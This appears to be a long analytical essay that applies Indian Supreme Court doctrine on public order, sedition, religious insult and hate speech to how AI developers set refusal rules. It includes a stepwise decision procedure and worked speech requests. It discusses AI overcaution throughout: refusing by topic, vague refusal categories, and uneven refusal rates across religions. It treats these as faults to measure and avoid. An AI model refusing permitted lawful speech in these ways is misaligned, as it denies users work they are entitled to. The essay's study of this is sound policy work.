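Subba Rao defined public order as public peace, safety and tranquillity. He held that a restriction must have a "proximate connection or nexus" with it, not a far-fetched, hypothetical or very remote one. He took this test from an earlier case about black-market traders. The government had argued that their trade would sooner or later disrupt rationing, which might then lead to breaches of the peace, and the court had found that chain too long. In Lohia's case the state's lawyer argued that urging even one person not to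 pay could eventually spark a revolution, which Subba Rao dismissed as hypothetical and imaginary. He also rejected the argument that citizens of a democracy should change a bad law only through the democratic process, and that urging people to break it is in itself a disturbance of public order.

The Court never decided whether Lohia's own speeches threatened the peace. It struck down the whole provision because it could not separate the valid uses from the invalid ones. The ruling is therefore easier to apply to a developer's refusal rule than to a model's single answer. A rule against helping users encourage lawbreaking would cover Lohia's speeches, the lawyer's advice and perhaps an essay in praise of Gandhi's salt march. A developer can see how much the rule covers by reading it, without knowing anything about a particular user.

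### The three circles

By 1965 Lohia was a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, and in custody again. The District Magistrate of Patna had detained him under emergency rules that allowed detention to protect public order, but the order referred to "law and order". In *Dr. Ram Manohar Lohia vs State Of Bihar And Others*, four of the five judges, including Sarkar (1965), found the detention illegal.

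Justice M. Hidayatullah explained the difference with three concentric circles. The largest is law and order, public order lies inside it, and the security of the state is at the centre. An act can fall in an outer circle without reaching the next one in. Two drunk men fighting breach law and order without disturbing public order. If the men belong to rival communities and one of them tries to stir up communal feeling, Hidayatullah wrote, people may begin to fear public disorder. The two fights may look the same, so an observer would need to know who the men are and how others might react.

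### Sedition after Kedar Nath Singh

In May 1953 Kedar Nath Singh told a village meeting in Bihar that police detectives were dogs and that the ruling Congress politicians were *goondas*, or thugs. He said a revolution would come and reduce capitalists, landlords and Congress leaders to ashes. A magistrate sentenced him to a year's rigorous imprisonment for sedition and for a statement likely to cause public mischief.

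The sedition section punished attempts to bring the government into hatred or contempt, or to excite disaffection towards it. In 1942 the Federal Court of India held that the essence of the offence was public disorder or the likelihood of it. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India, disagreed in 1947 and held that exciting bad feelings towards the government was enough.

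Sinha (1962), writing for five judges in *Kedar Nath Singh vs State Of Bihar*, chose the Federal Court's interpretation of the sedition section because the other would have made the section unconstitutional. He limited sedition to acts involving an "intention or tendency to create disorder", disturbance of law and order, or incitement to violence. Within those limits, citizens could criticise the government as strongly as they liked.

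Singh still lost. His lawyer had challenged the section itself and had not argued that the speech fell outside a narrower version of it, so the judges dismissed his appeal without applying their new test to the passage about ashes. They sent three related cases back to the High Court. The judgment therefore gives developers no worked example of the line between fierce criticism and sedition. The rule has still protected later speakers. In 2021 the Supreme Court quashed a sedition case against Vinod Dua, a journalist who had criticised the government in a YouTube programme. As The Better India reports, the judges said that every journalist is entitled to the protection of the 1962 judgment.

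In May 2022 the Supreme Court effectively suspended the use of the old sedition section while the government reconsidered it. Its successor, section 152, applies to a person who acts "purposely or knowingly" and carries a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. An explanation in the section protects criticism that seeks change by lawful means without exciting the activities it forbids.

It is uncertain whether Sinha's limit applies to section 152, which punishes the encouragement of separatist feelings without expressly requiring violence or disorder. The government can also defend the section under the sovereignty and integrity ground, which did not exist when Sinha ruled. In December 2024 the Rajasthan High Court read section 152 as requiring deliberate intent and warned against using it to suppress dissent, but that ruling binds only the lower courts in Rajasthan. In August 2025 the Supreme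 Court asked the government to respond to a constitutional challenge from S. G. Vombatkere, a retired major general who had also challenged the old offence. The section remained in force while that challenge was pending. A specification should describe the section as contested law and record when a lawyer last checked its status.

### A film and its hostile audience

*Ore Oru Gramathile* ("In One Village") is a Tamil film about a Brahmin woman who gets into college, and later the civil service, with a false caste certificate. It criticises India's caste-based quotas and argues for quotas based on economic need. One committee of film censors unanimously refused to certify it. A second voted eight to one in favour, and a third voted five to four in favour, subject to cuts. The Madras High Court then revoked the certificate, partly because it expected a volatile reaction in Tamil Nadu. The state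 government reported that several groups wanted a ban, and that a leader of one had threatened damage to cinemas.

In *S. Rangarajan Etc vs. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), the Supreme Court of India restored a film's certificate. Justice K. Jagannatha Shetty wrote that judges cannot balance free expression against other social interests as if the two had equal weight. To justify a restriction, the feared danger must not be remote or conjectural, and the expression must be inseparable from the harmful action, like a "spark in a powder keg". He added that the state has a duty to control a hostile audience, and that silencing the speaker would be a surrender to blackmail and intimidation. A model that followed the ruling could not refuse to write a lawful speech on the grounds that opponents of the speech might riot.

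Two parts of Shetty's formula are hard to combine. He required the expression to be "intrinsically dangerous", which suggests looking at the words alone. But he also compared such expression to a spark in a powder keg, and a judge can't tell whether words would have that effect without knowing something about the place where they are used.

### Section 66A and the line at incitement

Section 66A of the Information Technology Act allowed up to three years in prison for sending "grossly offensive" or menacing information by computer or phone. It also covered messages that the sender knew to be false and sent persistently to cause annoyance or inconvenience, among other effects. In November 2012 police in Maharashtra arrested two young women over a Facebook post questioning the shutdown of Mumbai after the death of the politician Bal Thackeray. One had written the post and the other had liked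 it. Shreya Singhal, a law student, challenged the section. In March 2015 two Supreme Court judges struck it down, in what Bhatia (2015), in *Free Speech Under the Indian Information Technology Act*, called a landmark judgment. (They also dealt with takedown orders to online services.)

Justice Rohinton Nariman distinguished discussion, advocacy and incitement. People may discuss or advocate any cause, however unpopular, and the state may restrict their speech only when it reaches incitement. He then applied both of Lohia's cases to section 66A. The offence did not require any effect on the community, because it covered a message to one person as well as a post to millions, and annoying somebody had no proximate connection with public disorder. The government could not rely on the separate ground of incitement to an offence either, because a message could annoy someone without inciting anyone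 to do anything.

Nariman also found the section too vague. Parliament had not defined words such as "annoyance", so neither citizens nor police could tell what was criminal, and people would avoid lawful speech to be safe. He pointed to two English prosecutions under similar wording. In each, courts at different levels had reached opposite conclusions about the same message. If trained judges could not agree, he reasoned, the words were too vague to define a crime. He held that the government's promise to apply the section reasonably could not save it.

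A refusal category such as "offensive or divisive political content" has the same faults. A developer could test it for vagueness by measuring how often models disagree about it, as He and colleagues did with other rules. The developer should also check whether the model has learned from arrests that had no legal basis. Police kept opening cases under section 66A for years after the ruling, and the Supreme Court ordered them to stop in October 2022.

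### Tendency against incitement

Sinha's "tendency" test and Nariman's "incitement" test can lead to different results, because a speech may tend to cause disorder even if the speaker urges nobody to act. Singh's speech predicted a revolution and praised it, but the passages in the charge did not tell the villagers to take up arms or set a date. Sinha's Court let the conviction stand, but most of the speech would probably count as advocacy under Nariman's categories.

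The disagreement goes back to the phrase "in the interests of" in Article 19(2). The Court read it very broadly in 1957, in *Ramji Lal Modi*, a case on religious insult. In 1960 Subba Rao explained that even this broad reading required an intimate connection between the law and public order. Sinha, one of the five judges in the 1960 case, again stressed the breadth of the phrase in his 1962 judgment on sedition.

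The tests that are hardest for the state to meet come from the smaller benches. Five judges decided *Kedar Nath Singh*, three decided *Rangarajan* and two decided *Shreya Singhal*, so Nariman could not have overruled the tendency test from *Kedar Nath Singh*. He did not need to, because he found that section 66A failed under either standard. A developer who tells a model to refuse only incitement is choosing the reading that protects speech most, but a five-judge decision still supports telling it to refuse anything with a tendency to cause disorder.

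The most defensible way to combine the tendency and proximity tests is to apply the proximity test to the tendency, since five judges also decided Lohia's 1960 case. Words would then have a relevant tendency only if disorder were likely to follow from them fairly directly. Careful lawyers would still disagree about some speeches, including Singh's.

### The doctrine as a decision procedure

No Indian court has set out these tests as a single sequence. A model could apply them to a request for a speech in this order:

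1. Identify the offence that a person would commit by delivering the speech. If there is none, write it.
2. Read the speech as a whole, without relying on one violent phrase or isolated passage.
3. Decide whether the speech discusses a subject, argues for a cause or tells people to act. In the first two cases, write it, unless disorder would follow closely from the words anyway.
4. If it tells people to act, decide whether the act is itself a crime. Incitement to an offence is a separate ground from public order, and it can justify a restriction even if no wider disorder would follow.
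5. For public order, decide whether the harm would disturb the community or only affect particular individuals.
6. List the events that would have to occur between the speech and the harm, including decisions by other people. If the chain is long or speculative, write the speech.
7. Disregard threats of violence from people who oppose the speech.
8. If the facts needed for steps 5 and 6 are missing, do not assume the worst.

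Step 8 follows *State of Bihar v. Shailabala Devi* (1952), a case about a political pamphlet. The Supreme Court of India accepted that the pamphlet's rhetoric might inflame an excited mob, but held that the government had to prove that such circumstances existed. Under this burden of proof, a model answers by default, the reverse of OpenAI's default to inaction.

### One speech in three versions

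Suppose a user wants a speech about farmers blocking a highway to demand better crop prices. The result depends on what the speaker asks listeners to do.

| Version | Content of the speech | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion | Why farmers have blocked highways in the past, what they gained and whom they harmed | Write it |
| Advocacy | Farmers are right to use blockades, and the union should consider one if talks fail | Write it |
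| Incitement | Take your tractors to a named junction tonight, close both carriageways and stay when the police arrive | Decline, and offer a speech for a lawful rally |

The discussion version is easy, although a model that judges by topic might still refuse it. The doctrine matters more for the advocacy version, where the speaker recommends an unlawful tactic, but a blockade would happen only if the talks failed, the union voted for it and farmers turned up. Lohia went further in 1954, when he directly urged people not to pay, and the Court did not accept that urging people to break a law in itself disturbs public order. The French experiment's critique prompt would probably have flagged the advocacy version, but under the proximity test the model should write it.

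In the incitement version, the listeners need only obey the speech for the blockade to happen. Obstructing a public road is an offence under section 285 of the new criminal code, punishable by a fine of up to 5,000 rupees. Under section 57, encouraging more than ten people to commit an offence can carry up to seven years in prison, so the speaker could face a far heavier penalty than the farmers. Step 4 is enough to justify declining, even if the protest would be peaceful.

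It is less clear whether the blockade would also disturb public order. In the 1960 case, Subba Rao quoted the American judgment *Cantwell v. Connecticut*, which lists interference with street traffic among the immediate threats a state may prevent. He was showing how American judges used the term, and did not hold that every traffic jam is public disorder in India. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that protesters in Delhi could not occupy a public road indefinitely. A ten-minute stoppage on a village lane would probably stay in Hidayatullah's outer circle, while a week-long closure of the main road into a city could well reach the next circle, public order.

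### Facts outside the text

The three versions are easy to sort because each states its context. Real requests are often less explicit. A user might ask for a short speech with the line "Let no truck pass until they listen" without mentioning a date or place. The line is a slogan at a union's annual dinner, but it could be an instruction that the crowd follows at once if someone shouts it from a tractor beside the highway an hour after news that a farmer has died in police custody.

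To tell these situations apart, the model would need to know who will hear the speech, where, when and in what mood. It has only the request, the earlier conversation and perhaps a web search. A trial court usually has police reports and witnesses, and it judges the speech after its consequences are known. Even the Supreme Court has sometimes considered itself too far from events to judge them. In *Virendra* (1957), a case about press restrictions in Punjab, it left the government to decide how serious the situation was and when and how far to restrict the press, according to the case notes in the Centre for Communication Governance's *Indian Case Law*.

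A model could ask the user whether the audience will be at the roadside when they hear the speech, and an honest organiser could answer. But the model cannot check the answer, and a dishonest user will say that the speech is for a seminar. The user may also not know how tense the district is, or the situation may change between the drafting and the meeting. Questions are worth asking when the wording is ambiguous and one fact would settle the matter. Questioning everyone who wants a strong political speech would burden lawful speakers and rarely stop anyone else.

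The model could instead assume a typical setting and write for an ordinary lawful audience unless the request suggests otherwise, since most people who want a protest speech probably need it for a meeting, a class or an article. This approach fits *Shailabala Devi* and is the better default for ambiguous requests. A mistake will usually matter little, because a user who wants a one-line slogan can write it without help.

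The comparison with a court is imperfect, though, because nobody in a private chat represents the people who might get hurt. In *Shailabala Devi* the government could try to prove that a mob existed. Without such a party, the burden of proof would almost never be met, and the model would assume a calm audience even during a riot. Assuming a tense crowd every time would be worse, because the model would then refuse most forceful speeches over a hypothetical danger, which is the reasoning Subba Rao rejected.

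An operator could supply some of the missing facts in the system prompt, for example that a particular district is under curfew. Such notices would help with local tension, which users are least able to report, but they would also give whoever writes them, most likely a government official, much of the discretion that *Virendra* left to the executive. Each notice should at least name the legal order behind it, the area it covers and the date it expires. Developers should also check its wording against the 1965 case, in which a magistrate's reference to "law and order" was not enough to justify a detention for public order.

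## Insult to religion: the Ramji Lal Modi case

India's nearest equivalent to a blasphemy law is the offence of insulting religion, formerly section 295A of the Penal Code and now section 299 of the code that replaced it. It applies to anyone who insults the religion or religious beliefs of a class of citizens with the deliberate and malicious intention of outraging that class's religious feelings. The Supreme Court upheld it as a public order law, although prosecutors don't have to prove that disorder was likely. A conviction requires proof of the speaker's intention, which a language model usually cannot observe.

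The colonial legislature created the offence in 1927. The Lahore High Court had just acquitted the publisher of a pamphlet mocking the Prophet Muhammad, because the law against promoting enmity between groups did not cover an attack on a dead religious leader. During the debate on the new section, Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who later founded Pakistan, asked the legislature to protect historians and honest critics of religion, and the intention requirement does this.

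### The article in *Gaurakshak*

Ramji Lal Modi edited, printed and published *Gaurakshak*, a monthly magazine devoted to protecting cows. Muslims in Uttar Pradesh had protested over an item about a donkey in a Hindi daily in Allahabad. The state prosecuted the people responsible for the daily, but the High Court eventually acquitted them. In December 1952, the state government ordered Modi's prosecution too, over an article in his magazine's November issue.

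The trial judge acquitted Modi of promoting enmity but convicted him under section 295A, and sentenced him to 18 months' rigorous imprisonment and a fine of 2,000 rupees. In October 1956 the High Court agreed that he had meant to outrage Muslims' religious feelings, but reduced the sentence to 12 months and 250 rupees. The Supreme Court of India refused to hear an appeal. Modi could still argue that the section itself was unconstitutional, and five of the court's judges considered that argument in *Ramji Lal Modi v. The State of U.P* (1957).

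Modi's lawyer argued that a speech law serves public order only if the offence includes a likelihood of disorder and the link between the two is close. He said that many insults to religion cause no disorder, but section 295A punished them along with those that do. Since the Court could not separate the valid uses from the invalid ones, he argued, it should strike down the whole section. He also pointed out, without much force, that the Penal Code listed the offence in its chapter on religion rather than the one on public tranquillity.

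Chief Justice S. R. Das dismissed the point about chapters quickly. The Constitution makes freedom of religion itself subject to public order, so an offence about religion can obviously have something to do with public order. He gave two answers to the main argument:

- Article 19(2) protects laws "in the interests of" public order, which is a much wider phrase than "for maintenance of" public order. If an activity tends to cause disorder, Parliament may punish it, even though some instances will pass off peacefully.
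- Section 295A does not cover every insult. It leaves out insults that people offer unwittingly, carelessly or without malice. Das wrote that the "calculated tendency of this aggravated form of insult" is clearly to disrupt public order.

The second answer is weaker than it seems, because whether an insult causes disorder depends mostly on its readers rather than on the writer's malice. A spiteful pamphlet that nobody reads will not start a riot, but a careless remark by a famous politician during a religious festival might. Das treated the connection between malice and disorder as obvious and cited no evidence for it. Three years later, in the first Lohia case, the Court adopted a proximity test close to the one Modi's lawyer had proposed, but it left the 1957 ruling in place.

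The ruling is also little help to a developer who wants to show a model an example of religious insult. It is the leading Indian judgment on the subject, but Das did not quote the article, describe what it said or define "malicious".

### A novel and a magazine cover

Later courts have applied the intention requirement strictly in one setting and loosely in another. The loose application came in a case about *Dharmakaarana*, a Kannada novel by P. V. Narayana about the twelfth-century saint Basaveshwara. Karnataka's state literary academy chose it as the best novel of 1995. In its twelfth chapter, the saint's sister Akkanagamma, the mother of another revered reformer, Channabasaveshwara, becomes pregnant outside marriage, and the village assembly forces brother and sister to leave. Several prominent people, including a former Vice-President of India, complained to the state government, and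 an association of the saint's followers sued to stop the award and the sale of the book. In 1997 the government ordered every copy forfeited.

In *Sri Baragur Ramachandrappa & Ors vs State Of Karnataka & Ors* (2007), two Supreme Court judges, including Justice Bedi, upheld the forfeiture order. The government had used section 95 of the old Code of Criminal Procedure, which let a state seize a publication that "appears" to contain matter punishable under certain provisions, including section 295A. Bedi reasoned that forfeiture prevents a crime rather than punishing one, so the government did not have to prove malice as a prosecutor would. It could infer the author's intention from the text, and anyone challenging the order had to show that the government was wrong.

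Narayana's lawyer said that the book as a whole praised the saint's family and that the community had long debated Channabasaveshwara's birth. Bedi read the scholarly articles the lawyer offered and found several theories about the father but no suggestion that the child was illegitimate. He concluded that Narayana had designed the chapter to hurt, and called the novel's praise for the saint "merely a camouflage". The judges had asked whether Narayana would remove the offending passages, but he was willing to remove only three or four references.

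The strict version comes from a case about the cricketer Mahendra Singh Dhoni. A magazine cover showed him as the Hindu god Vishnu with the title "God of Big Deals", a joke about how many brands he endorsed. Ramalingam recounts in *Dhoni’s case and use and abuse of hate speech laws* that people filed complaints in several parts of the country, and that the Karnataka High Court refused to quash one of them. The Supreme Court quashed that complaint in September 2016. In April 2017, three judges led by Justice Misra dealt with another complaint, from Andhra Pradesh, in *Mahendra Singh Dhoni versus Yerraguntla Shyamsundar and Anr*.

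Dhoni had asked for the Andhra Pradesh case to be transferred, but the judges quashed it. HuffPost India's *Supreme Court quashes complaint against MS Dhoni* (2017) quotes their finding that the allegations "do not remotely constitute the offence". The magazine's editor, who had not applied to the Court, got the same relief. According to SCC Online's *Complaint against MS Dhoni for allegedly hurting religious sentiments quashed* (2017), the judges also told magistrates to check that a complaint contains the basic ingredients of the offence before summoning anyone.

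The looser standard, under which Karnataka inferred malice from the text, is hard to justify for a model's refusal. A developer might defend it on the ground that a refusal, like a forfeiture, stops the words before they cause harm. But the Karnataka government had to publish its order with reasons, and the author could challenge it before a panel of High Court judges. Bedi relied on that remedy when he held that the forfeiture power was valid, and a chatbot's user has nothing comparable.

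### Punjab's sacrilege law

Section 299 protects every religion and carries a maximum of three years in prison. Punjab has passed a far harsher law to protect one scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, which Sikhs revere as a living Guru. *The Jaagat Jot Sri Guru Granth Sahib Satkar Act, 2008* originally controlled who could print and distribute the scripture. An April 2026 amendment added an offence of sacrilege that covers burning or tearing a copy, as well as words, signs and "electronic means".

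| Rule | What the state must show about intention | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 299 | Deliberate and malicious intention to outrage religious feelings | Up to three years in prison, a fine or both |
| Forfeiture, as Bedi read section 95 | Intention that appears from the text, unless the challenger rebuts it | Seizure of every copy |
| Punjab's sacrilege offence | A wilful and deliberate act with intent of desecration | Seven to twenty years in prison and a fine |

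The Punjab offence does not require malice, and the act need only be of a kind that hurts Sikh religious feelings, which is a lower threshold than outraging them. Someone convicted over a poem could therefore face a minimum sentence more than twice the maximum under section 299. Conspirators who intend to disturb the peace face ten years to life. Anyone who abets the offence faces the same punishment as the offender. This may worry a company whose model helps with drafts, though the prosecution would still have to connect the company to a deliberate act of desecration.

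Both Parliament and the states can make criminal law in India. If a state's criminal law conflicts with Parliament's, the state law prevails only if the President has assented to it. Scroll's *Punjab Assembly passes bill proposing life term for ‘sacrilege’* reports that similar Punjab bills from 2016 and 2018 lapsed or did not get presidential assent. Chief Minister Bhagwant Mann argued that the Governor's assent was enough for the new bill, according to Rediff's *Punjab assembly okays life term for sacrilege against Guru Granth Sahib* (2026). The Governor assented on 17 April. A defendant charged over words could still argue that the Act conflicts with section 299.

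Whether the amendment is in force is less clear. *Punjab Governor gives assent to anti-sacrilege Jaagat Jot Sri Guru Granth Sahib* (2026), from the state broadcaster News On AIR, reported that the state could apply it immediately, but the amendment's text says it takes effect on a date the government must announce in the official gazette. In June the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh temporal authority, gave the government a month to remove clauses it objected to. The objections were to the state's definition of religious terms, the printing of the scripture and the lack of consultation, and had little to do with free speech. Sikh legislators agreed to review the law, and IANS's *Akal Takht asks Punjab govt to remove objectionable clauses from Sacrilege Law* (2026) reported that the law would be on hold until they did.

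An undertaking by legislators does not suspend an Act. In November a committee of the Akal Takht was still asking the government about the "status of the stay", according to Hindustan Times' *Anti-sacrilege law* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that a meeting on 18 November ended without a result. A model would overstate what is known if it told a user simply that the amendment is in force, or that it is not. A specification should list the amendment as enacted and disputed, and require the model to give the date of its information.

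### The elements applied to three requests

To convict someone under section 299, a court must find all of the following:

1. The accused used words, signs, images, electronic means or something similar.
2. These insulted a religion or religious beliefs, or the accused attempted such an insult.
3. The religion or beliefs belonged to a class of citizens of India.
4. The accused intended to outrage that class's religious feelings.
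5. The intention was deliberate and malicious.

Neither actual outrage nor disorder is on the list. Many requests about religion will satisfy the first and third elements, so a model that judges by topic will flag nearly everything. Whether a request meets the full definition will usually depend on the second, fourth and fifth.

If a historian asks for a summary of the dispute over Channabasaveshwara's birth, the model should write it. It can explain that scholars disagree about the father, that in one tradition Akkanagamma conceived after swallowing blessed food, and that Karnataka banned a novel for telling the story differently. An account of a controversy is hardly an insult, and nothing in the request suggests malice. The Supreme Court's judgment reprints a long extract from the offending chapter in English, so words that are unlawful in a novel can be unobjectionable in a document that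 discusses it.

Accuracy matters more here than in most summaries. Bedi wrote that some basis in folklore, tradition or history might have counted in the author's favour. A model that invented a medieval source for the illegitimacy story would add the kind of unsupported claim he condemned, and the historian might publish it in good faith. For this request, the model should attribute each version to someone and leave gaps in the record unfilled.

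Another user wants a satirical verse in which Indra, king of the gods in Hindu mythology, hires a publicist after a series of scandals. Hindu texts describe Indra's seductions, and the obvious target is celebrity culture, as it was on Dhoni's cover. Some worshippers might still feel insulted, but that is not enough for the offence, because the user seems to want a laugh rather than to insult anyone. The model should therefore write the verse.

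The answer is less clear if the user asks for the filthiest verse possible about a widely worshipped god and gives no reason. Filth alone does not prove an intention to outrage believers, but a judge who read the verse as Bedi read the novel could infer one, so lawyers would probably disagree. A model could reasonably ask what the verse is for. It could instead write something rude about the god's adventures without sexual degradation, as long as it tells the user that the developer chose this limit.

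The third user wants a pamphlet to hand out at the gate of a mosque after Friday prayers, and says that it should make the worshippers lose their tempers. The user has therefore stated the intention in writing. The offence covers attempts, so it doesn't matter whether the worshippers would stay calm. The model should decline, and could offer to write a pamphlet that criticises a doctrine or the mosque's management. If the same user had asked for the text as a prop for a film about a riot, the fourth and fifth elements would be missing, though the model would have only the user's word that the text was for a film.

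### Whose intention counts

The offence assumes that whoever chose the words also had the malicious intention. When a model writes the words, there are three possible answers to whose intention counts, and each creates problems.

A prosecutor would naturally look to the user's purpose, but that purpose may form after the model has finished. Someone who asks for the Indra verse to amuse friends might post it a month later on a temple's page to start a fight. The model would have helped with a lawful joke, and no instruction could have enabled it to detect a purpose that did not yet exist. A third person could also copy the verse and use it maliciously without the user or the model knowing.

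A developer rarely intends any particular sentence its model produces. It may know that some of its millions of users will ask for insults to religion and get them. That knowledge could support a claim of carelessness, but Das said that careless insults fall outside the section. A company that built a chatbot to humiliate one faith would be different, since its instructions to the model would be evidence of malice. A company that learned of a stream of abusive output and kept it going because it attracted attention might also be different.

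A model can insult a religion without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story about an elephant, and the model adds a gratuitous slur about Ganesha, the elephant-headed god. The user did not want the slur and the developer did not foresee it. Criminal law cannot treat the model as the offender, because the offence applies to persons, and Indian courts have not had to decide in this setting whether a language model can intend anything. Section 299 therefore does not cover the slur, although nearly every developer would want to prevent it. A developer can forbid such outputs on grounds of quality or courtesy, but not by citing the section.

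A developer could avoid this problem by telling the model to ignore intention and refuse any text likely to outrage religious feelings. This rule would be easier to test, since a grader would need only the text and some knowledge of the religion. But it would remove one of the two grounds on which Das upheld section 295A. Modi's lawyer had complained that the offence covered harmless insults as well as dangerous ones, and Das answered that it covered only malicious ones. The complaint would be much stronger against a rule that didn't require malice. Such a rule would also block work by historians, satirists and many religious reformers, whose criticism believers have often found outrageous.

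Bedi's method is a compromise that still requires intention but infers it from the text. A model could ask whether the wording attacks believers gratuitously, whether the insult contributes to an argument or a story, and whether the piece as a whole has another purpose. These are sensible editorial questions, but they can lead to bad judgments. In the *Dharmakaarana* case, an award-winning novel that mostly praised its subject failed the test because of one chapter. A model that learned from this case to treat praise as a cover for insult would find malice in almost any text.

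Under the version closest to the 1957 ruling, the model would help unless the user's own words gave evidence of malice, such as a stated wish to provoke, a choice of audience that makes sense only as provocation, or a demand to degrade worshippers. A careful provocateur could avoid refusal by hiding the motive, and the model might then write fluent insults in a dozen languages. This is a real harm, but a stricter rule would do greater harm to users without malice.

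### Communal peace and the reward for threats

The main defence of the offence is that religious insults have led to killings in India, and that the state should act before the violence starts. Bedi quoted a 1976 judgment in which the Supreme Court said that "everyone's cranium must be saved from mayhem" before anyone can think freely. On this view the law protects debate as well as bodies, because people who fear a riot do not argue openly. (The government actually lost the 1976 case, because its order banning the book had not stated the grounds.)

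The other defence of Section 299 is that it respects religions equally. It covers every class of citizens, whereas the old English law of blasphemy protected only Christianity, and in practice only the Church of England. Bedi observed that most of the Indian cases he had seen concerned attacks on minorities or on people whom conservatives regarded as heretics, and he asked for extra care for the weaker groups. The 1957 case also concerned an attack on a minority, since the state prosecuted the publisher of a cow protection magazine for insulting Muslims.

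Punjab's Act fits it badly. The Anglican Church of India challenged the 2026 amendment in the High Court, arguing that it put one holy book above the others. Bar & Bench's *How are you aggrieved?* reports that in July the judges doubted whether a Christian body could bring the case. They pointed out that nobody had reported comparable incidents involving the Bible, and that the law protected the faith of most people in Punjab. A government may respond to the incidents it faces, but a law based on this reasoning gives the most protection to the religion with the most reported incidents.

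Critics say that section 299 has a similar flaw. If a law is valid because insults tend to cause disorder, a group that riots when insulted has a stronger claim to protection than one that stays calm, so believers who want a book banned have a reason to look dangerous. The Supreme Court recognised this problem in *Rangarajan*, the film case, when it refused to let threats of violence silence a lawful speaker. Das's reasoning in 1957 contains no such safeguard, because he did not ask whether the disorder would come from the speaker's supporters or from people attacking the speaker.

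Defenders can reply that no one can be convicted just because others are angry, since the prosecution must prove malice. Dhoni's case ended because there was no malice, despite complaints from several places. Defenders can also say that Narayana's opponents used letters and a lawsuit, so his case is evidence of organised pressure, not threats. Bedi rejected the argument that this pressure made the ban improper, on the ground that the government had considered the novel for itself.

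The weakness in this reply is that the intention requirement limits convictions well but does little to limit complaints. The Andhra Pradesh complaint against Dhoni dated from 2015 and continued until the Supreme Court stopped it in 2017. Dhoni could afford the lawyers. A student who posts a rude verse may face arrest and months of hearings before any judge considers malice, and the complainants lose nothing if the case fails.

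A model can reproduce this bias without anyone planning it. News reports and court records contain more about the religions whose followers complain most, so a model trained on them may treat jokes about those religions as dangerous and jokes about others as harmless. Testers can check for this by sending the model the same request with only the religion changed, for example a comic verse about a vain prophet, god or saint, and comparing how often it refuses. They need to choose the pairs carefully, because a picture that is welcome in one religion may be a grave insult in another. If large gaps in refusal rates remain after allowing for such differences, the model is giving more protection to whoever complains most, which neither defence of the law supports.

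## Hate speech: the Supreme Court's 2026 Upadhyay judgment

Developers often class abuse of religious or ethnic groups as hate speech, but no Indian statute defines the term. Prosecutors rely on other offences, chiefly section 196 of the new criminal code (section 153A of the old one). Section 196 punishes anyone who promotes, or tries to promote, disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups on grounds such as religion, race, language or caste. It concerns how communities feel about each other, whereas the religious insult offence protects believers' feelings. A vulgar verse about a god, for example, may offend worshippers without turning them against anyone. Section 196 can also apply when religion isn't mentioned, as when a speech sets two castes against each other.

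A developer who wants a model to follow Indian law on hate speech therefore has to assemble a definition from court decisions. In April 2026, two Supreme Court judges declined to provide one in *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay versus Union of India & Ors*. They also found no offence in a slogan about shooting traitors, which is a hard test for any model whose rules come from the courts.

### Definitions from earlier cases

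In *Bilal Ahmed Kaloo* (1997), the state of Andhra Pradesh had prosecuted a young Kashmiri man for telling Muslims in Hyderabad that the army was committing atrocities against Muslims in Kashmir. The Supreme Court acquitted him of promoting enmity because the offence requires at least two groups or communities. Stirring up one group's feelings without reference to another is not enough. A model can often tell from the request alone whether two groups are involved. The rule also protects people who accuse the army or the police of abuses.

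In *Pravasi Bhalai Sangathan* (2014), an organisation asked the Supreme Court for guidelines against hate speech by politicians. The judges declined to write any, but they described hate speech as an effort to marginalise people because they belong to a group. SabrangIndia's *The Supreme Court blinks when it comes to Hate Speech* quotes the passage, where they say that such speech lowers a group's standing in society, makes it harder for members to take part in debate, and can prepare the way for discrimination or violence. This description is wider than section 196, because speech can marginalise a group without setting two communities against each other. But no speaker was on trial, and the judges left the question of a definition to the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform. A developer can use the passage to explain why hate speech is harmful, but the passage does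 not create an offence.

The fullest guidance comes from *Amish Devgan* (2020). Devgan, a television presenter, had called a revered Sufi saint a plunderer during a debate, and later said he had meant a medieval ruler. The Supreme Court refused to quash the criminal cases against him. It said judges should consider who spoke and to whom, what was said, the time and circumstances, and the harm the words could do. A minister or a well-known presenter has more influence than a person on the street, so their words can do more damage. The judges also asked courts to be slower to punish harsh language from members of historically oppressed communities.

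As with public order, most of these factors lie outside the text of a request. The allowance for oppressed communities is especially hard to apply, because the model would have to ask for a user's caste or religion, could not check the answer, and would then give different users different help with the same words. The judgment is also a limited example of how the factors apply, because the judges decided only that the investigation could continue, not whether Devgan was guilty.

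### Two attempts to write a definition

Justice B. S. Chauhan, who wrote the *Pravasi Bhalai* judgment, later chaired the Law Commission. Its 267th report, of March 2017, recommended two new offences, one of inciting hatred and the other of causing fear, alarm or violence. The Delhi High Court's *Brinda Karat & Anr. versus State of NCT of Delhi* (2022) quotes the Commission's view that incitement to violence "cannot be the sole test", because speech can marginalise people without inciting violence. The Commission's draft offence of inciting hatred was narrower than that reasoning suggests, since it still required gravely threatening words or incitement to violence. Parliament included neither offence in the new criminal code.

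The southern state of Karnataka went further when its Assembly passed a Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill on 18 December 2025. The table compares the bill's definition, which Bar and Bench quoted from the draft, with section 196 and the Commission's draft.

| Text | What the speaker must do | Longest prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 196 | Promote, or try to promote, disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will between groups | Three years, or five for an offence in a place of worship |
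| Law Commission's draft on inciting hatred | Use gravely threatening words to cause fear or alarm, or advocate hatred in a way that incites violence | Two years |
| Karnataka bill | Say or publish something in public, out of bias, with intent to cause injury, disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill-will towards a person or group | Seven years |

The Karnataka bill seems to drop the *Kaloo* rule that a second community must be involved, because it covers ill-will towards a single person or group, living or dead. It also protects more characteristics, including gender, sexual orientation and disability. The Wire reported a minimum sentence of one year for a first offence and two for a repeat offence. According to South First's *Karnataka Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill 2025 passed in Assembly* (2025), the state's home minister cut the maximum for repeat offenders from ten years to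 seven. The bill would also let the state government order online content to be removed.

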